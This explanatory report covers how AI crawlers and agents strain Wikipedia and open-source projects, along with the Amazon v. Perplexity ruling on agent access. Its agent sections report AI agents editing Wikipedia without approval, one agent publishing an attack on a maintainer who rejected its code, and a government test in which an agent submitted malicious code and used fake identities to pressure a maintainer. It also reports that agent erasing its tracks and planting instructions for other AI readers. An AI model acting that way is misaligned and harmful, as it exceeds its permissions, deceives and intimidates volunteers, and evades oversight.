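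If a developer consistently used separate names for its bots, such as GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, a site could count each kind. OpenAI's agents at Wikimedia don't fit either kind well, because they crawled in bulk while carrying out tasks.

### Fewer people visit

Automated readers also affect a site when they answer a question so well that the person never visits. In October 2025, Wikimedia reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. It first had to separate human visitors from bots. Traffic had been unusually high around May, and according to heise online's *Wikipedia*, a large part of the increase came from bots built to evade detection. Wikimedia then reclassified its traffic from March to August 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. If the 2024 figures still include such bots, the true fall is smaller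 than 8%.

The bots themselves kept coming. Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion automated views of Wikipedia in 2025, or about 2,800 a second.

Wikimedia blames AI answers and social media for the decline. An essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, expresses more doubt about AI's role. It cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that visits to Wikipedia fell 23% between 2022 and 2025, and argues that younger people increasingly scroll through short pieces of content instead of searching. Both causes probably contribute, but the 8% and 23% figures don't measure how much of the decline is due to each.

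Readers matter to Wikipedia because some of them become editors and donors. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer of both. The foundation's draft 2026–27 plan estimates 1.5 billion monthly readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. If 8% of readers left and donors and editors fell in proportion, Wikipedia would lose about 616,000 donors and 22,000 editors. The real loss is probably smaller, because someone who only wants a date and gets it from a chatbot was never very likely to edit an article. It may also take years to appear, as fewer readers become new editors.

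### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Whether crawlers obey robots.txt depends on who runs them and what the file asks. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, from a request to slow down to a ban on every page. It found the highest compliance among crawlers that gather data for search marketing, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. For a total ban, it measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that went to the robots.txt file itself. A bot that read the file nine times and took one forbidden page would therefore score 0.9, while one that read it once and took one forbidden page would score 0.5, though both did the same harm.

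An earlier test, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), found a sharper difference between large companies and others. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' websites unprompted, and seven respected robots.txt. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, although it had complied when the researchers prompted ChatGPT to visit. The researchers also tested 23 crawlers that other companies supply to AI assistants. Only one properly fetched and respected the file, and 20 never requested it.

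These studies cover only crawlers that can be identified. Petrillo and Müller report that some of Wikimedia's visitors fake their identity, ignore robots.txt and get around rate limits, so a study of named bots probably overstates how well crawlers in general behave.

Crawlers that obey sites' restrictions may also give their users answers based on worse sources. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites research by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, who found that reputable news sites restrict AI agents far more often than misinformation sites do.

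### The defences and what they cost readers

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so sites under strain turn to measures they can enforce. Wikimedia chose rate limits, which cap how many requests a visitor may make in a set time. In March 2026 it began applying them to its APIs, where about a third of requests came from programs that did not identify themselves, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). Under *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026), a program known only by its IP address gets 500 requests an hour, a logged-out browser 1,000 and a logged-in bot 10,000, though Wikimedia may still adjust these numbers. Bots that a wiki's community has approved are exempt.

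At 500 requests an hour per address, a scraper needs 83 days to make a million requests from one address, but only two hours from a thousand addresses. A school whose pupils all share one address can look like a single heavy visitor.

Limits on automated traffic also affect volunteers who write small tools. On Wikitech-l (2026), the mailing list for Wikimedia's developers, one contributor worried that people who needed special permission for a modest analysis would not do it. Wikimedia answered that the limits for logged-in programs were generous, and that tools on its own servers were exempt for now. Another volunteer complained that each such change restricted them further. Wikimedia has also reversed its earlier advice that bots stay logged out, which made better use of the cache. It now prefers that they log in so that it knows who they are.

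Request limits work better if they reflect how much computing each request takes. Otherwise, a lookup of one paper counts the same as a search across millions. In July 2026, Crossref, which keeps the records that link scholarly papers to one another, introduced limits that depend on the type of request. It expects the change to affect a small number of users who send many complex requests from several addresses (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026).

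Computational puzzles make the visitor's browser do some work before the site sends a page. Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects use, gives the browser a random challenge. The browser adds a guess, puts both through a hash function and repeats this until the result starts with a set number of zeros. The site checks the answer in a single step. Four leading zeros in base 16 take 16⁴, or about 65,000, guesses on average. A laptop that makes a million guesses a second finishes in less than a tenth of a second, while an old phone that makes 50,000 takes more than a second. With six zeros, the laptop would need about 17 seconds and the phone over five minutes.

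The puzzle barely slows a well-equipped scraper, which usually solves it only once per site and then receives a pass. Solving the four-zero puzzle for 10,000 sites would take that laptop 11 minutes. Puzzles work mainly because many crawlers don't run JavaScript. For the same reason, puzzles block readers who have turned JavaScript off, as well as archives and small search engines, unless the site makes exceptions. A browsing agent passes as easily as its owner would, even if it opens 40 threads.

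A login wall is harder on readers. A forum that hides its archive from logged-out visitors will stop most crawlers, but it will also turn away people who arrive from a search engine with a question. Readers who sign up give the site a record of what they read. Petrillo and Müller say that a wall would conflict with Wikimedia's mission. A wall also doesn't stop agents that work inside a member's account.

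Blocking whole networks is quick, and engineers often do it while a service is failing. In January 2026, scrapers took down the Wikidata Query Service, and an engineer hurriedly blocked requests that didn't properly identify themselves. Novaknown found that the block also rejected a user whose program made two requests an hour. *MediaWiki Product Insights/Responsible Reuse* warns that scrapers increasingly route their traffic through home internet connections, so blocking those networks affects ordinary households.

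Bulk downloads do not take server capacity away from readers. Wikimedia offers compressed copies of Wikipedia's text, known as dumps, and Willison (2025) sees no excuse for crawling the site when these exist. That is right for text. But in a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues, a Wikipedia editor called HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had not published a dump of its 144 million media files for over a decade, although these were the files most in demand. Wikimedia's robot policy at the time let a bot download media at up to 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. If the files averaged 4 megabytes, a complete copy would take almost six years.

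Mueller replied that scrapers take material that Wikimedia already offers as downloadable dumps, because companies prefer one tool that works on every site. Better downloads would therefore do more to help researchers and considerate developers than to reduce server load. They also do little for an agent that needs the current version of a page.

Wikimedia also sells access. heise online's *Wikipedia becomes fee-based for AI bots* reports that its Enterprise service is free for occasional users and charges heavy ones. Readers pay nothing, but a scraper disguised as many home users can avoid the charge. Wikimedia plans to combine measures. According to Datta (2026), in *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, the foundation wants to move more commercial bots to Enterprise and halve the time its engineers spend fighting scrapers. A volunteer who runs one server has no staff to sell access and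 is more likely to install Anubis.

### Is this a tragedy of the commons?

Critics of AI crawlers see community sites heading for a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains from taking more of a shared resource, everyone shares the damage, and together the users ruin it. A developer saves some engineering work by scraping a site directly, while the site's donors pay for the servers.

Wikipedia's volunteers chose a licence that lets anyone copy their work. Wikimedia's guiding principles support such copies "regardless of motivation or purpose". HaeB argues that this matters because volunteers must be able to take the encyclopedia elsewhere if the foundation goes wrong. Agents and chatbots also bring that work to more people. The foundation roughly estimates that 5 billion people consume Wikipedia's content in some form, but only 1.5 billion read it on its sites each month.

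The reply is persuasive about copying the text, but it doesn't address the load on the servers. Copying an article leaves it available to the next reader, but a server that is busy with a scraper's query can't answer a librarian's. A licence to copy an article doesn't oblige anyone to deliver it a million times at their own expense. The same principles do commit Wikimedia to making bulk copies available, though, so its case against scrapers is weaker for the media files, because it had no bulk copy of them to offer.

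Some of the waste doesn't benefit even the companies that cause it, so it isn't strictly a tragedy of the commons. Petrillo and Müller report that several teams at one large company may each download the same data, apparently unaware of one another. Contacting the company might fix that. But when scrapers disguise themselves to get around a limit, a site has little choice but to enforce its rules against them.

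Community-run sites would still lose visits even if their servers cost nothing. A chatbot that answers from a database dump puts no load on Wikipedia's servers, but it doesn't send future editors to the site. Wikimedia's licences generally require reusers to credit their source, and a visible link would at least give curious readers a way back. *MediaWiki Product Insights/Responsible Reuse* criticises organisations running aggressive scrapers for often omitting this credit, an omission that breaks the licence terms more clearly than the copying does.

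The hobby forum is different because its members probably never released their posts under a free licence. Its owner can block bulk crawlers without breaking a promise, and can still let an agent fetch the brake thread for someone whose bicycle needs fixing.

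## Reviewing agent contributions on Wikipedia and in open-source projects

An agent that writes to a volunteer-run site, unlike one that only reads it, takes up volunteers' time as well as server time, because someone has to check what it wrote.

On Wikipedia, most edits appear immediately, and volunteers called patrollers check them afterwards, including every new article. In open-source projects, contributors propose changes through pull requests, and maintainers decide whether to merge them. Both systems relied on writing taking longer than checking. A paragraph with three footnotes might have taken an editor an hour to write and a patroller ten minutes to check. An agent can now write it in seconds, but checking it still takes ten minutes. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes the old arrangement as an informal social contract, under which editors put in enough effort that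 nobody has to "clean up after them".

Checking may even take longer than it used to, because mistakes are harder to spot in fluent text. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new Wikipedia editors, spot-checked their work in 2025, mainly to make sure that their citations were real. A patroller can find out in a minute that a cited book doesn't exist, but it takes much longer to find out that a real book doesn't support the sentence, because someone has to read the relevant pages.

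### One week of reviewing

Suppose the maintainers of a project can spend ten hours a week on reviews. People send 30 pull requests a week, each takes 20 minutes to review, and 60% are good enough to merge. The maintainers get through all of them and merge 18. (These numbers are invented.)

Agents then start sending 60 more pull requests a week. Each also takes 20 minutes to review, but only 10% are good enough to merge. The maintainers still have time for 30 reviews a week. If they work in order of arrival, they review ten pull requests from people, merging six, and 20 from agents, merging two. The project now merges eight changes a week instead of 18, although 24 good ones arrive, and the backlog grows by 60 a week.

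The reviewing time per merged change is the time per review divided by the share of changes accepted, which here is 33 minutes for people's work and 200 minutes for agents'. Better agents would therefore greatly reduce this time, as would anything that makes bad contributions quicker to reject.

Ten percent is too low an estimate for some agent-written code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, over half of those without changes. But a developer had chosen to use the tool each time and probably often knew the project. The figure is weak evidence about the code that unsupervised agents send to strangers, or about the newer agents of 2026.

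### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia. It wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles, including one about Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers. *TomWikiAssist*, published in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about the encyclopedia, calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that could have passed a casual review.

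Patrollers flagged the writing as AI-generated on March 6. On the account's discussion ("talk") page, TomWikiAssist replied that it was an AI agent running on Claude through OpenClaw, and it put a notice on its profile. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent admitted having no bot approval and said that continuing without it was a plausible reading of the rules. One editor posted a string of text designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. An administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for editing at scale without approval.

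A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. Less than a week later, the administrator asked on the agent's talk page what it had been for. The agent answered at length and named its alleged operator, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. An editor posted the string again, this time without effect, and later found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts. The agent responded with a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and asked uninvolved editors to file it formally. Wikipedia's administrators then blocked it from the talk page too.

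The agent continued its protest on Moltbook and on its own blog, where a March 12 post called the block fair but objected to the questioning. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. Jacobs said he had sent the agent to Wikipedia because important material was missing. According to the agent, it chose the articles itself and nobody approved its edits beforehand.

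The articles seem to have done little harm. Arguing about them took far more of the editors' time, and most of the argument was unnecessary because the editors had grounds to block the agent as soon as it admitted that it had no approval. As one editor said in a discussion that The Wikipedian followed, editors should respond the same way to a real agent and a person pretending to be one.

On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits to many articles through home internet connections. It ignored warnings and never argued, and administrators blocked it too. Its silence probably made it easier to deal with once editors had noticed it, but also left them with no admission that it was an agent.

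Agent edits take time to check even if no reader sees them. In October 2026 Wikimedia said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had edited its wikis. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Wikimedia's finding that almost all the edits were tests and that none were on pages general readers see. Greig reports that some were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The agents lacked the approval that Wikipedia's rules require, and Wikimedia complained about the effort it took to uncover them.

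### Wikipedia's bot approval and its rule on AI text

Wikipedia has allowed bots for more than two decades, but only with permission. Its bot policy requires permission because bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption.

An operator who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia files a public request that describes the task and the software, and other editors can comment. The Bot Approvals Group consists of technically skilled volunteers approved by the community. A member can allow a short trial, review the results and approve the bot for that task. Running an unapproved bot, or using an approved one for a different task, can lead to a block.

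A trial works well for a bot that repairs broken links, because 50 trial edits give a fair idea of the next 50,000. A few hours of scrutiny at the start can replace thousands of separate checks. Jacobs's agent had a broader job, adding whatever was missing. From a good trial article on Long Bets, the group would have learned little about the agent's next article, on a different subject with different sources.

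Editors also disagreed over whether the bot rules cover an agent that edits no faster than a person. The wording quoted on Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group talk page suggests that they do. Under that wording, editors who use semi-automated tools are more likely to count as bots if they work faster, edit more or have "less human involvement", and an agent whose edits nobody reads beforehand meets the last condition at any speed. Large-scale page creation needs approval too. In 2023 one editor asked whether anyone had ever applied under these two provisions and believed that nobody had.

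Wikipedia's rule on AI-written text applies whether or not a bot is involved. Volunteer editors adopted it on March 20, 2026, two weeks after patrollers flagged TomWikiAssist. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The time that reviewing took was a large part of the reason for the rule. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, was also concerned about agents, and told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person with a chatbot.

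The previous guideline banned only new articles that a model had written from scratch. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after a person has reviewed them, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
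- Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, within the limits of a separate guideline.

Even the copyediting exception carries a warning that a model may change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it (reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026).

Neither exception covers an agent working alone, because both assume a human editor and one also assumes a human author. Other language editions make their own rules. German editors passed a ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

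As critics point out, editors largely can't enforce a rule about who wrote a text when judging a single well-written edit, but they can judge an account by its record. According to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once editors have established that a user has a history of AI use, any later reviewer may revert that user's edits to existing pages without examining each one. The reviewer may also propose articles that are essentially the user's own work for a special deletion process. Reverting an agent's 40 edits this way saves more than six hours if each would have taken ten minutes to check. But it also removes any accurate edits, and a wrongly accused editor could lose months of work.

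### Matplotlib and the agent that answered back

Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, depends on volunteers. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes a post in which one of them, Scott Shambaugh, describes a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents. In response, the project began requiring that any new code have a person behind it who can show that they understand the change.

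In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request with a small speed improvement. The maintainers had marked the task as a good first issue for newcomers. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile pointed to OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

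Many readers asked why matplotlib hadn't accepted the AI agent's code if it was good. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that writing up the task had taken longer than making the change would have. The project writes up such tasks so that beginners can learn on something small but useful, and an agent that won't come back gains nothing from the lesson. In later discussion, the maintainers also decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge, whoever had written it.

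A commenter on Shambaugh's blog argued that the project could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on those technical grounds. A technical reason might well have been better received, but the maintainers found it only after further discussion. A rule that lets them close a request without that discussion is meant to save them this time.

Shambaugh also spent days dealing with reporters and strangers because of the attack. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly from people who had read its post but not the full exchange. Ars Technica then ran, and later withdrew, an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him.

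GitHub's terms make the owner of an agent account responsible for it, but at first nobody knew who owned this one. The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. Whether the agent attacked Shambaugh on its own initiative matters for judging the operator and the model. It matters less to maintainers, because either way a routine rejection can now bring a personal attack with almost no effort or risk for the person responsible.

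### Curl and GitHub's controls

Curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. A false report can take longer to dismiss than a bad pull request, because a maintainer has to treat it as urgent and try to reproduce the flaw. After a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments at the end of January 2026, though people can still report flaws.

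If a report costs ten cents to generate and a reward is $1,000, sending reports is profitable even if only one in 5,000 is correct. Maintainers would spend about 2,500 hours reviewing the other 4,999 at half an hour each. Ending the reward removes the motive to send guesses, but it also stops paying careful researchers, who may now spend their time elsewhere.

GitHub also gives maintainers some blunt tools for limiting contributions. They could already temporarily restrict comments and pull requests to people who had contributed before. In February 2026, GitHub added settings that turn off pull requests for a project entirely or accept them only from collaborators, the people the project has already given access.

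Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, began in 2025 to require contributors to disclose any help from AI. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, later released Vouch, a system in which someone the project trusts has to vouch for a newcomer before the project will consider their code. Projects can share their lists of trusted contributors, so someone who has earned trust in one project doesn't have to start again in another.

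### A malicious pull request from a government test

In July 2026 an agent tried to get harmful code past a real maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran several models on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19.

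In the most serious case, the agent tried to solve the challenge through a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the maintainers, submitted a pull request containing malicious code and created several false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

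The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that the people were real. In October 2026 AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

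People had used this tactic before. In 2024 a developer discovered that a contributor known as Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning trust while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the overworked maintainer was too slow. AISI's agent made a much cruder attempt, but it did so within four days and without anyone having to write its messages.

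Maintainers should give little weight to new accounts that praise a change or complain about delay, however many there are. They should also check a contributor's explanation against the code itself. A member of the public who was suspicious of code from the AISI agent opened it in an isolated environment, which is a sensible precaution with any stranger's code.

AI reviewers could do some of the checking, but a project that lets a model approve changes would be open to attack through planted instructions. AISI's agent planted such instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. If a person makes every decision to merge, a model could still safely help with rejections, for example by pointing out that a change fails the project's tests.

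### When agents' work is worth having

Some of this work is useful. In September 2025 Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent curl a long list of suspected faults that AI analysis tools had found, and the project fixed dozens of them. Stenberg, one of the best-known critics of AI-written reports, praised the results. Rogers's list was useful partly because of the tools and partly because he knew enough to filter out false findings before anyone at curl had to review them.

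Many projects also have more bugs than their maintainers can fix. The sole maintainer of a small library with 200 open bug reports may be glad of a working fix from any source. Some fixes are also quick to check. If the agent supplies a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, a maintainer can confirm in a couple of minutes that the bug was real, though not that the fix is safe or easy to maintain. In the invented project above, cutting a review from 20 minutes to two would reduce the review time per merged agent contribution from 200 minutes to 20, which is less than for a person's contribution.

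Wikipedia has no equivalent of an automatic test, because a person has to compare each statement with its source. Co-founder Jimmy Wales would not let AI edit articles directly and called its fabrications "very, very bad" even in newer models (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He did think agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. This division of labour makes sense, because an editor can dismiss an irrelevant alert in seconds and still writes the text when an alert is relevant.

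Jacobs was also right that Wikipedia has gaps. Editors who reject a competent article on Long Bets leave readers with less information, at least for a while. But patrollers can't know the article is competent until they have checked it, and they didn't choose when it arrived or how many more would follow.

### How much reviewing time each rule saves

In the invented project, reviewing all 60 weekly agent contributions would take 1,200 minutes, twice the time the maintainers have. The table shows the estimated review time for the same 60 contributions under different rules.

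| Rule | Reviewing time for the 60 | How the saving fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on agents' work | 60 minutes, at one minute to close each | Undeclared agents get full reviews, and the project loses about six good changes |
| Disclosure | 1,200 minutes if maintainers still review everything, and much less if they review people's work first | Operators who expect to go to the back of the queue stay silent |
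| A person must explain the change | 300 minutes, at five for each exchange | An operator can paste in a model's explanation |
| Approval for a set task | 60 minutes for a trial, then 120 a week to check one in ten | A trial predicts little if the agent does something different each time |
| Reputation or vouching | Almost none, because software turns strangers away | It also turns away newcomers, and a patient attacker can earn trust |

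A ban saves maintainers the most time for the least effort, provided that they can recognise the agents. If half of the contributions come from agents that nobody spots, the time maintainers spend rises from 60 minutes to 630. A disclosure rule saves less time, but maintainers can still go through agent contributions when they are free and keep the good ones. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the change. Unlike a ban or a disclosure rule, this shifts part of the work to the operator, who has to read the code before defending it.

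Requiring reputation is the only one of these rules that doesn't depend on knowing whether an agent wrote the code. It suits a widely used library that attracts attackers and has plenty of regular contributors, but it suits Wikipedia less well because the encyclopedia needs new editors, and most of them don't know any existing ones. A newcomer who corrects a date and is told to find a sponsor first will probably give up.

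## Enforcing the rules in court

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, began when Perplexity declined to follow Amazon's rules, though it knew them and had the means to comply. The dispute became the first case in which a US federal appeals court ruled on whether AI agents may legally enter a website for their users, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

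### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using agents on its site. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that, before the release, Amazon told Perplexity its AI products had no permission to use the store. Amazon wanted Comet's agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, to identify itself in its user-agent string. Perplexity refused, and it had little to gain by agreeing because Amazon intended to use the identification to block the Assistant.

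Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco on November 4, 2025, after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed to keep out Comet, Perplexity's AI tool. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while a case is pending. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* quotes her finding of "strong evidence" that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that two appeals judges paused the order the following week, before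 it took effect. On August 4, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order.

### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers?

Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a victim has to prove. The defendant must have:

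- intentionally accessed a computer
- done so without authorisation, or gone beyond what was authorised
- obtained information as a result
- obtained it from a "protected" computer, which covers practically any computer on the internet
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

Amazon easily met the last condition, because the hours its employees spent building tools to block Comet counted as a loss. The two courts disagreed because they focused on different conditions. Chesney considered whether Amazon had authorised the visits, which it plainly hadn't, while the appeals judges considered who had made them.

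Suppose the bicycle owner asks Comet to find brake pads on Amazon. The browser, running on the owner's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, where a model chooses the next step, such as opening the third result. The servers send the instruction back to the owner's computer, where the Assistant clicks and the browser requests the next page, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

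The panel found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers, then considered whether it had used the Assistant as a tool to access them. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a 2021 Supreme Court decision, Van Buren v. United States, defines "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one. The judges held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's system by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The Assistant could not be the one accessing it either, because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so that left only the user.

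The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Comet's visits were hacking, the owner who asked for brake pads might have committed a crime by helping. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law also failed. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but the panel held that it still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

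This last step seems the weakest. The owner asked for brake pads, but Perplexity's model chose which result to open, so it isn't obvious that the owner alone caused that request. The panel's answer makes most sense when the user watches the agent and could have made the same clicks, and less sense when an owner tells an agent to keep the bicycle in working order and doesn't check on it until parts arrive. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects courts to look more closely at what agent developers do for their users, and says that a developer who crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" will become responsible.

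### The Facebook precedent

Amazon's best precedent was the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in Facebook v. Power Ventures. Power ran a site that gathered people's messages and contacts from several social networks onto one page. It also sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised access. Perplexity had also continued after Amazon sent it a letter.

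The panel distinguished the two cases by the route the requests took. Power's own systems had caused the messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The 2016 judges had focused on permission and largely assumed access. The panel also considered Meta v. BrandTotal, a 2022 case about a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.

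| Software | What it did | Machine that contacted the platform | Position under US hacking law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Collected members' data and sent messages | Power's own | Liable |
| BrandTotal's extension | Copied data already on the user's computer | The user's | No access by BrandTotal |
| Comet's Assistant | Chose and carried out clicks | The user's | The user has access, so Amazon's claim will probably fail |
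| An agent in its developer's cloud, such as Muse | Chooses and carries out clicks | The developer's | Left open |

A cloud agent like Muse looks more like Power than Comet does. If its developer ignored a shop's cease-and-desist letter, the shop could argue that the developer's own computers were entering its system without permission. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both say the cloud design carries more risk. The distinction is easy to apply, but it has little to do with harm. The shop sees similar clicks either way, and Comet's screenshots can send a customer's order history to Perplexity's servers, just as a cloud browser would send it to Meta's.

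### How far the ruling goes

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

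Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter because the August ruling depends on a description of which computers communicate with which, and a trial judge who found the description wrong would have to reconsider the question of access.

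### The case for Amazon

Amazon's strongest argument is that customers can't grant permission that isn't theirs to give. The judges in Power Ventures compared Facebook to a bank, which can throw out a customer's friend who arrives carrying a shotgun, even if the customer has let the friend open their safe deposit box. Amazon also has to deal with the consequences when something goes wrong in a customer's account.

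Prompt injection makes an agent in a logged-in browser a security risk. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, notes in its discussion of Amazon's complaint that people who let an agent transact for them place a huge amount of trust in it. But the danger is mainly to the customer, who chose the agent. The panel was not convinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns or by the argument that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product.

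Amazon also makes an argument about openness. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that delivery apps respect restaurants' decisions about whether to take part, and that online travel agencies do the same with airlines. The comparison is reasonable for a service that resells or takes orders in its own name, but it fits Comet less well because the buyer is Amazon's own customer, using an account Amazon gave them.

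Advertising is probably a large part of the dispute. Sellers pay Amazon when somebody clicks on a sponsored listing. If an agent clicks on six sponsored listings while comparing brake pads, six sellers may pay for a shopper who never saw their products. Amazon can filter out those clicks only if it can tell that an agent made them, which is difficult when the Assistant looks like Chrome. If the agent identified itself, Amazon could filter out its clicks without blocking it. Amazon wanted both to make the agent identify itself and to block it, which weakens the argument that it only needed accurate counts.

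### The case for Perplexity

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than a browser displaying pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the panel didn't choose between the two descriptions.

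The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that if a website's disapproval were enough to make a browsing tool illegal, companies could also forbid password managers and screen readers. In 2020, for example, Facebook threatened the small developer of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws for changing how Facebook looked to the browser's users.

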